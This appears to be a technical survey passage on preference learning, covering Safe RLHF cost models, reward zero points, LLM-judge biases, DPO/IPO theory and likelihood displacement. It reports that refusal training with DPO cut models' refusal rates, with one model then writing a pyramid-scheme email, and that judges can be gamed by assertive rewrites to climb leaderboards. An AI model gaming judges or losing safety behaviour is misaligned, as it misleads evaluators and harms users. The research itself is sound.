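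The later rounds also included prompts from researchers who tried to provoke harmful answers, so the fall in harm isn't due to the labels alone. When the team replaced the cost model with an ordinary safe-or-unsafe classifier, harmlessness improved far less, which suggests that the pairwise comparisons supply useful detail within each class. Without the labels, there is no threshold for adjusting the multiplier, and the method reduces to subtracting the cost with a fixed weight. The team tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced safety and helpfulness as well as the full method.

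*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that comparisons overwhelm the labels in this loss, because six answers to a prompt have six labels but form 15 pairs. When both answers in a pair are harmless, the model must still give one a higher cost. The paper gives two examples of harmless answers that the Safe RLHF cost model scored as unsafe (0.80 and 0.70), while a purely supervised model scored them as safe (0.05 and 0.35). The counting argument seems weaker than the examples, because every pair in the loss above also brings in both of its labels. The higher cost in a pair can also be below zero, as with −1 and −3. But a trained network can still score harmless answers as unsafe, even if the loss doesn't require it.

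*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without labels, but still counts any answer with a cost above zero as harmful. Comparisons give no reason to set the threshold at zero.

Even a well-placed cost limit of zero can fail if engineers apply it only to the average. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". A harmful answer with a cost of 2 and a very safe one with a cost of −3 have an average cost of −0.5, which meets the limit.

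### Letting raters reject every answer

A rater who must choose between two bad answers still produces a winner. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add the option of rejecting all the answers and give this option a reward of zero. For answers with rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, the model's probabilities are

P(choose answer i) = e^(R_i) / (1 + sum of e^(R_j)),

P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + sum of e^(R_j)).

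Ryu and colleagues anchored their contrastive score the same way, with a "none of these" option. If two answers have rewards of 1 and −1, the model predicts that raters will reject both 24% of the time. Adding 3 to both rewards lowers this to 2%, so the rejection rate in the data determines the constant added to the rewards. A positive reward means raters would choose the answer over rejection more than half the time.

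Raters may be stricter about a factual question than about a poem, so a reward of zero marks what is acceptable for a particular prompt. An answer with a reward of 2 isn't necessarily better than an answer with a reward of 1 to a different prompt.

The zero also depends on how often rejections appear in the data. Suppose raters reject both answers 10% of the time and choose each answer 45% of the time. If an engineer resamples the data so that all three outcomes are equally common, Rho and Lee's formula implies that every estimated reward falls by 1.5. An answer with a true reward of 1 would then have an estimated reward of −0.5 and look unacceptable.

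Rho and Lee used the threshold to improve best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. In their experiments on film reviews, the number of unacceptable answers it returned more than doubled as N grew from 1 to 32, presumably because more samples gave the reward model more chances to overrate a bad one. Their own method generates answers in small batches and stops once one passes the threshold. When tuned for reliability, it returned 70% fewer unacceptable answers than ordinary best-of-N sampling and could decline to answer if nothing passed. When tuned for speed, it was 22% faster on average.

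Some datasets already contain the data for such an anchor. Rho and Lee point out that the public dataset HelpSteer2-Preference includes the label "Neither response is valid", but its creators used the label only to decide which examples to discard.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead uses labels of good, normal and bad. Its reward model assigns a probability to each rating on a fixed scale, and training raises the chance that the preferred answer gets a higher rating than the rejected one. The scale has a top and a bottom, so a one-sided preference can't produce an infinite score, but it can drive two mediocre answers to opposite ends. The quality labels counteract this by concentrating each answer's probabilities in the matching part of the scale. Across four model sizes, adding the labels changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and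 0.7 points. We should expect a small effect if the benchmarks mostly test ranking, which doesn't depend on the zero point.

### Comparing answers or rating them

If the zero point is hard to recover from comparisons, one could collect ratings instead. Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa et al., 2025) tested whether these judges are easier to distract when they compare answers or when they rate them one at a time.

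They used four open models from the LLaMA 3 and Qwen2.5 families as judges. For each pair of answers to questions from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, they recorded which answer the judge favoured. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering tone without changing its content, and ran the judge again. The verdict flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers, and in about 9% when it rated each answer from 1 to 7. All three tones had similar effects.

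A low flip rate doesn't prove that a judge is good, since a judge that gave every answer a 6 would never change its verdict. Tripathi and colleagues partly addressed this objection with a second test, for which they wrote answers that broke one, two or three formatting instructions and paired each with an answer that followed them all. Comparisons and ratings both identified the better answer well at first. When the team made the worse answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially for answers that broke only one or two instructions, while ratings stayed about as accurate as before. The test probably favours ratings, because formatting instructions are easy to check one by one, unlike humour or style.

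When both answers followed every instruction, the judges also usually picked a winner if asked to compare them. They declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of comparisons, even though the prompt allowed ties, but gave the two answers identical ratings in 85 to 93% of cases. Developers could exploit this weakness to climb leaderboards based on comparisons. Making the answers of three low-ranked chatbots more assertive raised the chatbots considerably in rankings based on comparisons, but much less in rankings based on ratings.

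The order of the answers matters too. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), language models judged which of two texts was more relevant to a search query. Swapping the texts changed the verdict in about 24 to 45% of cases, depending on the model. Verdicts that stayed the same after the swap were highly accurate, so judging each pair in both orders is a useful check. The models' confidence was not a useful check. For one model, it averaged 0.979 on correct verdicts and 0.964 on wrong ones.

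Comparisons still have advantages over ratings. Human raters made fewer errors when comparing in the experiment by Shah and colleagues, and the experts who judged Chinese paintings agreed more closely. Raters also agree more often when they compare one quality at a time. In the Safe RLHF project, they agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. *Who can we trust?* (2026) and *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) both cite earlier findings that language models' comparisons match human preferences better than their ratings do.

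The advantage of comparisons over ratings may come from the rating scale rather than from better judgment. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested both methods against human scores for research papers. Comparisons did better at first, but the advantage disappeared once the team recalibrated both methods, which means the ratings had ordered the papers about as well but put them in the wrong places on the scale. In an earlier study that the paper discusses, most ratings were 6 or 7. When ratings are that close together, moving the acceptance cut-off by one point can change the decision for a large share of the papers, even if the order is good.

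## DPO on one-sided preferences

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, so the unlimited reward gaps that are optimal for one-sided labels appear in the language model's own probabilities.

### From penalised reward to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues started from the best policy under the KL-penalised objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/τ) and divides by Z(x), which is a sum over every possible answer. They avoided computing that sum by solving the formula for the reward:

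r(x, y) = τ × log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + τ × log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same τ × log Z(x), so it cancels and leaves a loss that depends only on the language model and its reference model:

loss = −log σ( τ × [ log( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − log( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ) ] ).

The term τ × log(π / π_ref) acts as the answer's reward, and researchers call it the implicit reward. Training on this loss requires no reward model or newly generated answers. Each step pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, with a weight that shrinks as the margin grows. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weight, the language model degenerated. In their tests on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO with the weight matched or beat RLHF at summarisation and dialogue.

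### Equal losses for very different models

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. Raters prefer the first to the second and never see the third. The table compares the reference model with two models that training could produce.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Third | DPO loss (τ = 1) | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.095 | 0.26 |
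| Model B | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.095 | 0.86 |

Models A and B have the same loss because both make the preferred response ten times as likely as the rejected one. But model B almost never gives the preferred response, since both of its probabilities are 1/60 of model A's. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) point out in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves the DPO loss unchanged. Both probabilities can also fall in real training, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports for Pythia-410M, a small language model.

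The KL penalty distinguishes the two models, but the loss derived from it doesn't, because the derivation guarantees only that each model is the best policy for some reward function. Model B is the best policy if the third response has a much higher reward than the other two (0.9, against −3.4 and −5.7). No comparison includes the third response, so the data can't rule this out. A separate reward model would also have to estimate the third response's reward without any comparisons that include it, but that estimate would be fixed before the language model trained on it.

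The loss also measures the ratio relative to the reference model. If the reference model makes the rejected response 20 times as likely as the preferred one, cutting that factor to 2 lowers the loss, even though the model still favours the rejected response. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only if the best RLHF policy ranks the preferred response first. Otherwise, they say, DPO can get stuck while the model still favours the rejected response, because the gradient shrinks as the ratio improves.

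However, the derivation above doesn't use that condition. If the reference model is lopsided enough, the best RLHF policy also favours the rejected response, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so both methods seem to share this drawback of staying close to the reference. How much the gradient shrinks depends on τ. In the example, the weight on the pair starts at 0.5τ. By the time the two responses are equally likely, it has fallen to 0.05τ if τ is 1, but only to 0.43τ if τ is 0.1.

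### Why unanimous labels defeat the penalty

Azar and colleagues rewrote the objectives of RLHF and DPO in terms of win rates. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, both methods maximise the average of

log( q / (1 − q) )

minus the KL penalty, where q is the chance that a response beats another one drawn from the data. Raising q from 99% to 99.9% counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. As q approaches 100%, the expression grows without limit, so a KL penalty of any finite strength eventually loses.

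If 80% of people prefer one answer, three independent labels all agree 52% of the time, and ten all agree 11% of the time. A single label always looks unanimous, and preference datasets often have only one per pair.

Azar and colleagues tested this on a toy policy with three possible responses and one adjustable score for each. The dataset had one label per pair: A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. They trained the policy for 18,000 steps and repeated each setting ten times. DPO moved all the probability to A at every penalty strength they tried.

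DPO also drives the probability of a response with no wins to zero at any penalty strength. Ford's condition for finite scores fails in both cases. Azar and colleagues consider this problem less disruptive than the first, because it distorts only one probability, but much more common. If every response in a dataset appears in exactly one pair, half of them have no wins. One lost comparison is weak evidence against a response. Azar and colleagues argue that the policy should stay close to the reference model where data are scarce.

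### IPO's finite gap

Azar and colleagues proposed an alternative, IPO, which maximises the average of q itself. Since q can't exceed 1, the KL penalty remains effective.

Suppose the reference model splits evenly between two responses, raters always prefer the first, and the compared responses come from the same even split. The first response wins 75% of the time against a random opponent, because half of its opponents are copies of itself, each counted as half a win. The second wins 25% of the time. IPO's optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(win rate/τ) and rescales, which gives the first response a probability of σ(0.5/τ). This is 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1, while under DPO it goes to 1 at both values. At τ = 10, IPO gives the first response a probability of 0.51, so a strong penalty keeps the policy near the reference model.

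On a dataset of labelled pairs, the IPO loss for one pair is

loss = ( log( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − log( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ) − 1/(2τ) )².

The theorem that IPO has a single best policy assumes that the comparisons can include every response the reference model can give, and no others. Azar and colleagues show in an appendix that if the comparisons never include the third of three responses, the loss fixes only the ratio of the first two's probabilities, so infinitely many policies are optimal. At τ = 0.217 the target ratio is 10, so models A and B from the table both have an IPO loss of zero.

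Drawing the compared responses from the reference model satisfies the assumption in principle, but any finite dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. Jiang and colleagues conclude that in practice the best IPO policy is almost never unique. IPO therefore determines the gap between the two log-probabilities but not their level.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a model can meet IPO's finite target, with zero loss on a pair, and still rank the pair wrongly. At τ = 1, meeting the target corrects a wrong ranking only if the reference model makes the rejected response at most 1.6 times as likely as the preferred one. At τ = 0.1, the limit is 148 times.

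*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) reports another oddity, that under IPO, further evidence that one response is better than another can bring their scores closer together. Suppose B beats A and C beats B, and the target gap is 1. IPO then places C two units above A. If raters also confirm that C beats A, the target for that gap is 1 as well, and the least-squares fit to all three targets reduces it from 2 to 1.33.

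### All the minimisers on disjoint pairs

Fisch and colleagues worked out which models minimise the DPO loss when no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter. The loss approaches its minimum exactly when the total probability of the rejected responses goes to zero and every preferred response keeps some probability above zero. That probability can be as small as one in a billion, so the minimisers include models that almost always produce text found in none of the pairs. The penalty strength changes how fast training approaches such a solution but doesn't remove it.

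They argue that the assumptions are fairly close to practice, since datasets have few labels per pair and language models have billions of parameters. But the proof covers only the solutions where the loss is lowest, and training may not reach the worst of them. With a single pair and a separate score for each response, gradient descent raises the preferred response's score, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount and leaves all others unchanged. From the starting point in the table, the preferred response gains probability throughout, and the ratio reaches 10 when the probabilities are about 0.657 for the preferred response, 0.066 for the rejected one and 0.277 for the rest. With a single pair, the preferred response can lose probability only if responses share parameters, as they do in any real language model.

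Fisch and colleagues studied shared parameters in a bag-of-words model, which gives each word one score. A text's probability depends only on the scores of its words, not their order. Suppose the vocabulary is "good", "bad" and "film", the preferred response is "good film" and the rejected one is "bad film". Both contain "film", so DPO doesn't change its score. It raises the score of "good" by an amount s and lowers the score of "bad" by the same amount.

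| s | "good film" | "bad film" | "good good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.163 | 0.022 | 0.443 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.0001 | 0.903 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.0000003 | 0.987 |

The loss improves in every row, but most of the probability flows to a string that repeats the one word that distinguishes the preferred response. Fisch and colleagues proved that this happens in general in such a model, and that an upper bound on the preferred response's probability falls at every step. (The probability itself can rise first, as it does here.)

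The preferred response loses probability faster when the two responses are more alike. In this example, each unit of s eventually divides the probability of "good film" by about 2.7. If the responses had ten words and shared nine of them, each unit would eventually divide the preferred response's probability by about 8,000. Stopping training early doesn't solve this well, because pairs with little in common may still need more training when the preferred responses in similar pairs have already lost too much probability.

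A real language model predicts each word from the words before it, so it can learn to start with "good" without learning to repeat it. The bag-of-words model shows that shared parameters can lower the probability of a preferred response, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Bringing back the reward model

In ordinary RLHF, the underfitted reward model keeps reward gaps finite. Suppose the reward gap between two responses is 5 and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. The best RLHF policy then gives the preferred response a probability of 0.993 at τ = 1 and 0.62 at τ = 10, so a larger τ keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as intended.

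Fisch and colleagues restore this protection through reward distillation. They first train an ordinary reward model on the preference pairs. They then train the language model to make the difference between its implicit rewards match the difference between the reward model's scores:

loss = ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) − τ × [ log( π(y₁) / π_ref(y₁) ) − log( π(y₂) / π_ref(y₂) ) ] )².

The scores are finite, so the target is also finite. Engineers can compute all the scores before training starts, and the reward model can be larger than the language model. IPO is the special case in which every preferred response has a reward of 1 and every rejected response has a reward of 0.

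Fisch and colleagues proved that distillation gives the best RLHF policy for the chosen reward, provided that the pairs cover every prompt and response. With limited pairs, the loss still does not determine the level. At τ = 1 and a reward difference of 2.3, models A and B both have a distillation loss of almost zero. Distillation can improve coverage, because the reward model can score pairs that no human has labelled. But the team's natural choice was to reuse the labelled pairs, which gives up that advantage.

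The second remedy, pessimism, allows for errors in the reward model. It selects the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the reference model across a set of plausible reward models. The set may contain no good reward model if it is too small, but if it is too large, some member will penalise any change and the policy will barely move from the reference model.

In practice, Fisch and colleagues train on the distillation loss for whichever reward model fits the policy best and add a version of the KL penalty that averages over the reference model's answers:

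average over y from π_ref of log( π_ref(y) / π(y) ).

This term grows without limit as the new model's probability for any response that the reference model gives approaches zero. It is 0.34 for model A and 2.37 for model B, so it constrains the level that the comparisons do not determine. Adding it to DPO does not require a reward model.

### Longer answers and wider margins

A model can also widen the margin through response length, without giving better responses. A response's implicit reward, like its log-probability, is a sum over its tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02, a 100-token response gains 2 and a 400-token response gains 8. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) describes this dependence on length as a drawback unique to DPO, because an ordinary reward model gives each response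 a single number. The paper's remedy, SamPO, samples the same number of tokens from both responses before computing the margin.

Raters tend to prefer longer answers, and labels with this bias can teach any reward model to favour length. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that a DPO model's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses like those in its training data. On answers generated by the trained model, however, length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in implicit reward, so a check on the original pairs would have missed the problem.

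The bias can build up if engineers use the implicit reward to label new pairs for another round of DPO. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the winners chosen this way were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. Adding a length penalty to the implicit reward made the length differences much more balanced.

Fisch and colleagues tested their remedies on preference data biased by length. They trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries, relabelled all the pairs with it and treated its scores as the true measure of quality. From these pairs they built training sets of 30,000 examples in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time, depending on the set. Longer summaries won 61% of the time in the full relabelled data, so the sets that favoured short summaries were the most misleading. The researchers then trained a small version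 of Google's PaLM 2 on each set with DPO, IPO and several variants of their own methods.

All the methods improved on the starting model. When longer summaries won at most half the time, every method that used distillation beat both DPO and IPO, and pessimistic distillation from five reward models generally did best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, plain distillation from a single reward model did best. Adding the pessimistic penalty to DPO without a reward model did no better than distillation. This supports the argument that RLHF benefits from its explicit reward model, although the experiment measured resistance to biased labels, not whether preferred responses became rarer.

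The successful five-model ensemble required knowing the bias in advance, because the team trained each reward model on a subset of the data with a different preference for length. The language model often ended up matching a reward model whose bias was opposite to that of the language model's own training set. An ensemble made from different stages of one reward model's training gave no gains.

The benefit was also small on data without a planted bias. When another language model judged responses to a set of helpfulness prompts, the five-model version won 49.7% of its comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%. Distillation from a single reward model won and lost equally often.

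### How the choice of pairs moves the optimum

More labels would make unanimous samples rarer, but DPO's result could still depend on how the pairs were chosen. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that if preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, two sampling schemes that both cover all responses can lead to different best DPO policies, even with unlimited labels.

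At DPO's optimum, each response's average predicted win rate equals its observed win rate, with each opponent weighted by how often the response is compared with it. In the earlier example that breaks the Bradley-Terry rule, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73% of the time. If all three pairs are compared equally often, the gap between A's and B's implicit rewards is 0.68. If almost all comparisons are between A and B, the gap is about 1. If almost all are between A and C, and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs, the gap is about 0.5.

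A limited model can cause a similar problem even when preferences follow Bradley-Terry. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with unlimited data and perfect optimisation in which the policy can't represent the true rewards. DPO moves the policy in the right direction, in the wrong one, or perhaps not at all, depending on how often each pair appears. Under more favourable assumptions, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proves that DPO's shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to the number of labels, though its size still depends on which pairs the labels cover.

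One way to improve coverage is to keep collecting comparisons of the current model's own answers. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that training on a fixed dataset can produce a policy that has a low loss but chooses bad responses outside the data. Fresh comparisons would quickly expose the problem with model B, because the response it gives 98.9% of the time would appear in nearly all of them.

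But repeated rounds can bring back the extreme policies that IPO was designed to prevent. In the earlier two-response example, one round of IPO at τ = 1 gives the winner a probability of 0.62. If that model becomes the reference for the next round, the next round adds the same gap again. After ten rounds the winner's probability is 0.993, and it approaches 1 with further rounds. Chen and colleagues proved that when each round uses the latest model as its reference, the policy collapses onto the top response for a broad class of consistently ordered preferences. Keeping some weight on the original reference model prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still become very concentrated.

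If preferences form a cycle, repeated training may never settle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.5 + a. Let λ be the share of sampled responses that come from the current model, and α the weight of the current model in the reference. Chen and colleagues proved that IPO keeps oscillating around the even split if

α² + a²λ² / (3τ²) > 1.

With 70% win rates, τ = 0.1 and a fixed reference model (α = 0), the left side is 1.33 when all responses come from the current model and 0.33 when half come from a fixed source.

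They checked these patterns on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated chatbot answers. They built 4,924 consistently ordered cases and 118 cyclic ones, with four responses each, and simulated 3,000 rounds of the update formula without training a language model. Relying more on the current model, or weakening the penalty, made the ordered cases concentrate more and the cyclic ones oscillate more. The cycles arose partly because they picked a rating criterion at random for each pair, so one comparison might reflect helpfulness and the next a different quality.

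## Refusal training that made models refuse less

The DPO loss lets a preferred response become less likely as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this problem likelihood displacement, which they define as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the training loss also falls. The harm depends on which responses gain the lost probability. They call the displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, such as the same refusal in other words, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as answers that comply with a dangerous request.

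### Training on refusals

The team worked with two chat models, Google's Gemma-2B-IT and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both already refused most unsafe requests, and the training was meant to make them refuse more:

1. Take 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse, and set 15% aside for testing.
2. Have the model write two responses to each prompt.
3. Have a judge model label each response as a refusal or not. Prefer a refusal to a non-refusal, and let a reward model choose if both are of the same type.
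4. Train the model on these pairs with DPO, going through them once.

On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops were similar on the test prompts. One prompt was a request for an email to draw retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's two original responses were refusals in almost the same words, but after training it wrote the email.

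For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO was mostly lowering the probability of one refusal to favour another. The average log-probability of the preferred responses also fell, by 48.1 for Llama and 59.2 for Gemma. A fall of 48.1 makes a response about 10²¹ times less likely. Choosing the winner at random when both responses were of the same type led to similar results, so the reward model's preferences between such responses weren't the cause.

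Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates and used the largest one that still lowered the loss, so a smaller one might have done less damage.

### One prompt and one word

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, interference between training examples, or responses with many tokens in common. Razin and colleagues removed these complications by training on a single prompt in each run, with one-token responses. Each prompt asked whether the model would make a particular statement. In a talk also titled *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin (2025) gives an example of such a statement: doing bad things is sometimes necessary to achieve important goals.

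They first fine-tuned three models to answer such prompts with words like "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Never". They then ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt and one pair of words, and repeated this with ten prompts per pair. To rule out unstable training, they discarded any run in which the loss ever rose.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Largest fall in the preferred word's probability | Notable gains by words with a different meaning |
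|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two words were opposites, the probability went to other forms of the preferred word, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. When the two words had similar meanings, some of the probability went to words that meant something else.

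These are the largest falls between any two training steps, and the harmful shifts were mostly brief. Training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" within five steps in all eight usable runs, by 0.40 on average. By step 100, the largest gains were in "no" and "No" with a space in front. In Llama, "Sure" gained 0.86 over the full 100 steps despite its temporary fall. The evidence from Gemma is weaker still, because "yes" and "Yeah" had among the three largest gains in only a few of the ten runs.

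IPO, which has a finite target for the gap, didn't prevent the problem. With IPO, OLMo's probability for "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01 at worst, and its probability for "Yes" had risen by 0.50 after 25 steps.

### How preferring "No" can raise "Yes"

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. It also has a vector for each token in its vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies each number in the token's vector by the matching number in the hidden state and adds the results, which is called taking the dot product.

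Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". This raises the score of "No" relative to "Never", but it also changes the score of every other token whose vector has a nonzero dot product with that direction.

Suppose the vocabulary has three words with the vectors No (−1, 2), Never (−2, 1) and Yes (2, 0), and the hidden state starts at (0, 1). The scores are then 2, 1 and 0. No minus Never is (1, 1), so moving the hidden state by t in that direction takes it to (t, 1 + t). Each unit of t adds 1 to No's score, subtracts 1 from Never's and adds 2 to Yes's.

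| t | No | Never | Yes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.003 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.0002 | 0.73 | 7 |

The margin, which is the gap between the log-probabilities of "No" and "Never", keeps growing, so the DPO loss keeps falling even as "Yes" becomes the most likely answer. If we read the first number in each vector as how affirmative a word is, "Never" is further from "Yes" than "No" is, so moving away from "Never" also means moving towards "Yes".

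With d for the direction of movement, w for a token's vector and p for its probability, No's log-probability changes at the rate

w_No · d − sum over all tokens z of p_z × (w_z · d).

"No" becomes more likely only while its score rises faster than the probability-weighted average score. Its rate of gain falls from 0.40 at t = 0 to −0.19 at t = 1, crossing zero at about t = 0.56, when "Yes" becomes more than twice as likely as "Never".

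For real token vectors, Razin and colleagues split the direction d into a part along the preferred token's vector and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part doesn't change the preferred token's score but can raise the scores of others. It was the longer part for all six pairs in the first table. For Gemma's "No" and "Never", its length was 3.14, compared with 0.16 for the part along "No". Token vectors tend to encode meaning, so moving mostly perpendicular to "No" can raise the scores of words unrelated or opposed to it.

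The example holds the token vectors fixed, but real training changes them too. This helps the preferred token by raising its score and lowering the rejected token's, without affecting any others. Razin and colleagues proved that if training changed only the token vectors, the preferred token could never lose probability in this one-prompt setting. It loses probability because training also moves the hidden state, which all tokens share. Fisch and colleagues' bag-of-words model also required shared parameters for preferred responses to become less likely.

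Other training examples can make the preferred answer even less likely. The hidden states of different prompts usually point in broadly similar directions, so a pair that favours "Sure" over "Maybe" on one prompt tends to raise the probability of "Sure" on others as well. If "Sure" is already more likely than "Maybe" on a prompt where the preferred answer is "No", the extra pair tends to make "No" less likely.

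### Finding the pairs that cause displacement

For responses of many tokens, the hidden states within the two responses also matter. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how alike a pair looks to a particular model, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. Then

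CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w.

A higher CHES score should mean more displacement. The exact theorem multiplies each dot product between two hidden states by a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's predictions at those two positions. CHES sets all of these coefficients to 1, which is a rough simplification, since only about 69% were positive in the team's measurements.

To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and took five subsets of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained a separate copy of the model on each subset. In every model they tried, ranking the subsets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Preferred responses lost a great deal of log-probability in the highest-scoring subset and gained some in the lowest. The results were similar on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm,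 and with IPO.

Two simpler measures, edit distance and the dot product of the two responses' last hidden states, failed the same test. Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, and earlier work had linked it to displacement. The preferred responses gained probability for almost every subset ranked by these measures, so neither measure had picked out the harmful pairs.

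Part of CHES's success may come from response length. Suppose every hidden state is the number 1. A preferred response of 10 tokens and a rejected one of 20 then have a CHES score of 10 × 20 − 10², or 100. If the lengths are swapped, the score is −200. Real hidden states behave somewhat like this, because over 99% of the dot products between them were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. High-scoring pairs also often had a longer rejected response. Length alone might therefore have ranked the subsets fairly well, but the comparison did not include it.

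### Three ways to stop the fall in refusals

For the refusal data, Razin and colleagues used a version of CHES that replaces the sums with averages, which removes this effect of length (both scores in the example above become zero). Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each.

They compared ordinary DPO with three alternatives. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. The second kept all the pairs but added a term to the loss that rewards a high likelihood for the preferred response. The third replaced the pairs with more distinct ones from SORRY-Bench, each consisting of a refusal and a non-refusal. A variety of models wrote these responses, and human raters labelled them.

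| Training | Change in preferred log-probability, Gemma | Change in preferred log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| With a likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| On human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| On the 5% with the lowest CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the likelihood term |

Filtering raised the refusal rate even though the preferred responses still lost probability, so this displacement seems to have been benign. When a pair consists of a refusal and a harmful answer, training moves the model away from compliance, and the probability that the refusal loses likely goes to other refusals. The log-probability of the preferred responses is therefore an incomplete warning sign, because it doesn't measure which responses gain probability.

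The filtered set also had only about 18 pairs (5% of about 370), so a single pass over it involves far less training than a pass over the full set. None of the compared runs used a random 5%, which would have separated the benefit of choosing good pairs from the benefit of training less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, and refusal rates fell again beyond that, which fits either explanation.

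The likelihood term is less wasteful because it keeps all the data, but it requires choosing a weight. The team tried three weights for each model and kept the one with the highest refusal rate on the training prompts.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland proposed a different mechanism in 2024, which they called the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of an already unlikely response moves probability mainly to the most likely response, and the probability of every other response can fall, including the preferred one.

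The effect follows from softmax. A gradient step that lowers one token's log-probability raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability. Suppose the most likely token has probability 0.70, the preferred one 0.20, another 0.09 and the rejected one 0.01. A step of size 1 on the scores adds 0.70 to the top token's score and only 0.20 to the preferred one's, while the rejected token's score falls by 0.99. The new probabilities are about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The preferred token has lost almost a third of its probability, although the step targeted only the rejected one.

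If the rejected token had started at 0.50 and the preferred one at 0.10, with 0.35 for the top token and 0.05 for the other, the same step would have raised the preferred token to 0.11. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this dependence on the rejected token's starting probability to explain why preferred responses often lose probability late in DPO training. By then the rejected responses are already rare, so pushing them down further takes more probability from other responses.

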